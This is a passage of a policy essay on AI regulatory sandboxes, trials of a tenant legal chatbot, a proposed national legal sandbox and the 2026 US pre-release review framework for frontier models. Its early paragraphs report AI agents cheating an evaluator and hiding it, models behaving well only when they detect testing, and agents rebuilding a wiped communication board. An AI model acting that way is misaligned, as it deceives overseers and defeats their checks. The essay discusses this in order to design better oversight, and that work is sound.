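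*Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey of AI sandboxes by the data policy nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, explains that some models pass internal tests but do worse in real conditions. A trial with real users is a good way to catch this.

A trial is less useful if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations has warned that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them. The agents at OpenAI cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. If a model behaves well only while it detects monitoring, a longer trial will produce more misleadingly reassuring data. The tenant chatbot might run on such a model, but its narrow task gives it fewer ways to do damage, and a lawyer can judge each document without knowing why the model wrote it.

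### Comparing, stopping and deciding

A regulator can offer the chatbot to a random half of tenants and compare the two groups. This is harder with a frontier model, because people without access would use its predecessor or a rival, and its wider effects, such as a change in the number of lawsuits, would reach both groups. Researchers can still compare results on one task at a time, but such evidence is scarce even where it would be fairly easy to collect. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales now have Microsoft's AI assistant, and concludes that AI is spreading through British justice faster than independent evidence about its effects on the people involved.

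Whoever checks an AI system also needs the power to stop it, or at least a close connection to whoever has that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frontier companies currently build the models and decide what to do with them, while outside evaluators can warn the companies but not stop them. A legal regulator that hired technical staff could both check and stop a single chatbot.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that nobody should trust a power to stop until it has been used or tested. A court could test its power to stop by switching the chatbot off for a day and checking that tenants with urgent deadlines still got help. Switching off a frontier model for a day would disrupt many businesses, and the pressure to leave it running grows with the number of users. A partial stop can also fail. After OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had built to communicate with each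 other, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

At the end of the chatbot's trial, the regulator can grant a license, refuse one or change the rule for everyone. But a decision on a frontier model may come too late to matter. If a company releases a new version every two months and a proper check takes six, the company will have released three newer versions by the time each check ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long their systems take to build and to check.

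These problems concern a trial of the whole model, but regulators can still test one service that runs on it. A good trial of the tenant chatbot could show that the model handles Utah evictions well under a lawyer's supervision, but not that the model is safe to release for every other use.

### The case for trials

Supporters say regulators learn more from watching a service than from imagining it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives two examples:

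- Utah's AI office spent its first half-year on mental health, and the legislature then passed a law on mental health chatbots.
- France's data protection authority worked with the national employment agency on a generative AI tool for job seekers. It then recommended standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal data, and filters that block sensitive terms.

Both are gains in knowledge about how to write rules and design tools, but neither shows that patients or job seekers ended up better off.

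Another argument for trials is that they let regulators match their supervision to the risk. A ban and an open release both treat a simple will the same way as a custody dispute. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) summarizes international guidance that regulators should ask whether a sandbox is the least intrusive way to reach their goal.

A regulator must estimate the risk before the trial has measured it. Under Washington State's early proposal, applicants would have scored the likelihood and impact of each possible harm, and a board would have corrected the scores. The scores would still have been guesses, but outsiders could have compared them with the results.

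The Canadian legal scholars Ford and Ashkenazy are more cautious. In *Is the innovation sandbox a regulatory multi-tool?*, they argue that financial sandboxes came with the assumptions that new products are nearly always good and that customers will weed out the bad ones. The second assumption is doubtful in law, where clients often cannot recognize bad advice. They still think sandboxes may suit law better than finance, and they see giving choices to people who now have none as a legitimate aim.

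### A national legal sandbox

A single state may be too small to attract software companies or to produce enough data. In 2023, the law professor Drew Simshaw, in *Toward National Regulation of Legal Technology*, proposed a national sandbox that states could choose to join. An independent nonprofit would run it in four steps:

1. It evaluates applicants with the help of experts in technology, data, ethics and bias.
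2. It recommends which rules a state should waive for each service.
3. It monitors the services and collects the same data from all of them.
4. At the end, it recommends a license, a refusal or a broader reform.

Each state's supreme court would make the final decision on which recommendations to follow. Simshaw points out that states already depend on national bodies for bar exams and model ethics rules. In medicine, states license doctors while a federal agency regulates the devices they use.

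Washington's planners estimated that it would cost $600 to review one application and $2,400 to review that company's reports over two years. If 20 states each did this for the same company, they would spend a total of $60,000, compared with $3,000 if they shared one review.

A national program would also help detect rare harms. If states with a quarter of the US population joined, and people there used the services as often as Utahns did, the program would reach 300,000 uses in about six months. Pooled data would be less useful for evictions, because deadlines and defenses differ by state, so a chatbot could be reliable in one state and wrong in another.

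Under the plan, companies could still choose not to join. Simshaw acknowledges only that the data would suffer if too many states stayed out at first. He also warned that legal technology could become too common to regulate in practice, as ride-hailing apps did in many cities. This has largely happened with general chatbots. A national sandbox would be more attractive to companies than Utah's, because one application could let them operate in many states, but a company that already serves the whole country without permission would still gain little.

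### Four objections

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which companies steer a regulator toward their own interests. A sandbox makes this more likely because its staff work closely with the companies and need some of them to succeed. Established competitors can also gain influence, as in Utah, where the state bar now runs the program. The best response is to publish the rules and results and to use evaluators whom the companies do not pay. Open release does not avoid the problem, because the companies then judge themselves.

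Permission can also look like an endorsement. To tell consumers that a service was experimental, Simshaw wanted a national version of Utah's badge, which the court later withdrew. A regulator can forbid companies from advertising its permission, but it is harder to correct the impression that a service must be safe because the government let it open.

A more serious moral objection is that people in need become the test subjects. A tenant who can afford a lawyer does not need the experimental chatbot, and consent means little from a tenant who has no other help. Supporters can reply that poor tenants already use unsupervised chatbots. This is convincing only if the trial gives them real protection, such as review by a lawyer and insurance that pays for mistakes. Ford and Ashkenazy also mention the alternative of spending more on legal aid, which needs no test subjects.

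Finally, a temporary waiver can outlast the planned trial while the regulator puts off a permanent decision, as in Utah and Ontario. A strict end date would prevent this but could leave clients without help in the middle of a case. A better rule would set a date by which the regulator must publish a decision and let companies finish cases already begun.

### How frontier models reach users now

Staged release, in which the developer gives a new model to selected users first and to everyone else later, is the closest thing to a supervised trial for frontier models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. At the US government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. The government reportedly approved a broad launch 12 days later. OpenAI agreed to this process, but RANE reports that it did not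 want such a process to become the long-term default.

The request followed a June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order rules out any licensing requirement.

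| Feature of a supervised trial | Staged release by a developer | The 2026 US framework |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The developer decides | Voluntary on paper |
| First users | A group the developer selects | Partners the developer and government select together |
| Harms under review | Whatever the developer chooses | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Pass mark | Set by the developer, if there is one | A secret threshold for which models the framework covers |
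| Comparison group | None required | None in the order |
| Power to stop | The developer can cut off access | None in the order |
| Decision at the end | The developer's | None in the order |

One advantage of the framework over the legal sandboxes is that experts can examine the system before any outside user gets it. But the partners' early access mainly gives defenders time to prepare. The order's stated purpose is to help them protect critical infrastructure, for instance by fixing weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them. That may prevent a lot of damage, but it does not test how the system will affect ordinary people.

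The framework's secrecy is a bigger weakness. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finalized the framework in August but had not published it a month later. Officials later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Critics of capture worry about the kind of access described in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which reported that the main companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out.

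Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the criteria for choosing partners. The National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that research centers with no funding from developers assess the standards, and that the government publish the criteria for partners.

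The government has shown that it can stop a model, though it did so outside the framework. On June 12 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use. Access returned on July 1, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the system licensing in all but name, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government gave little warning and used criteria the public has never seen. The supervisor of a trial needs the power to stop it, but companies and users also need to know what would lead to a stop.

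A stronger version would need a law. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in a piece about the order that courts would quickly block compulsory approval without clear authority from a statute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines what such a law could do. Regulators would authorize risky models based on independent tests, some done during training, and could first demand more tests or better safeguards. This would let regulators stop a model as well as check it, and could catch dangerous behavior before release. But people could still use foreign models, and harms too rare to appear in the tests would still reach the public.
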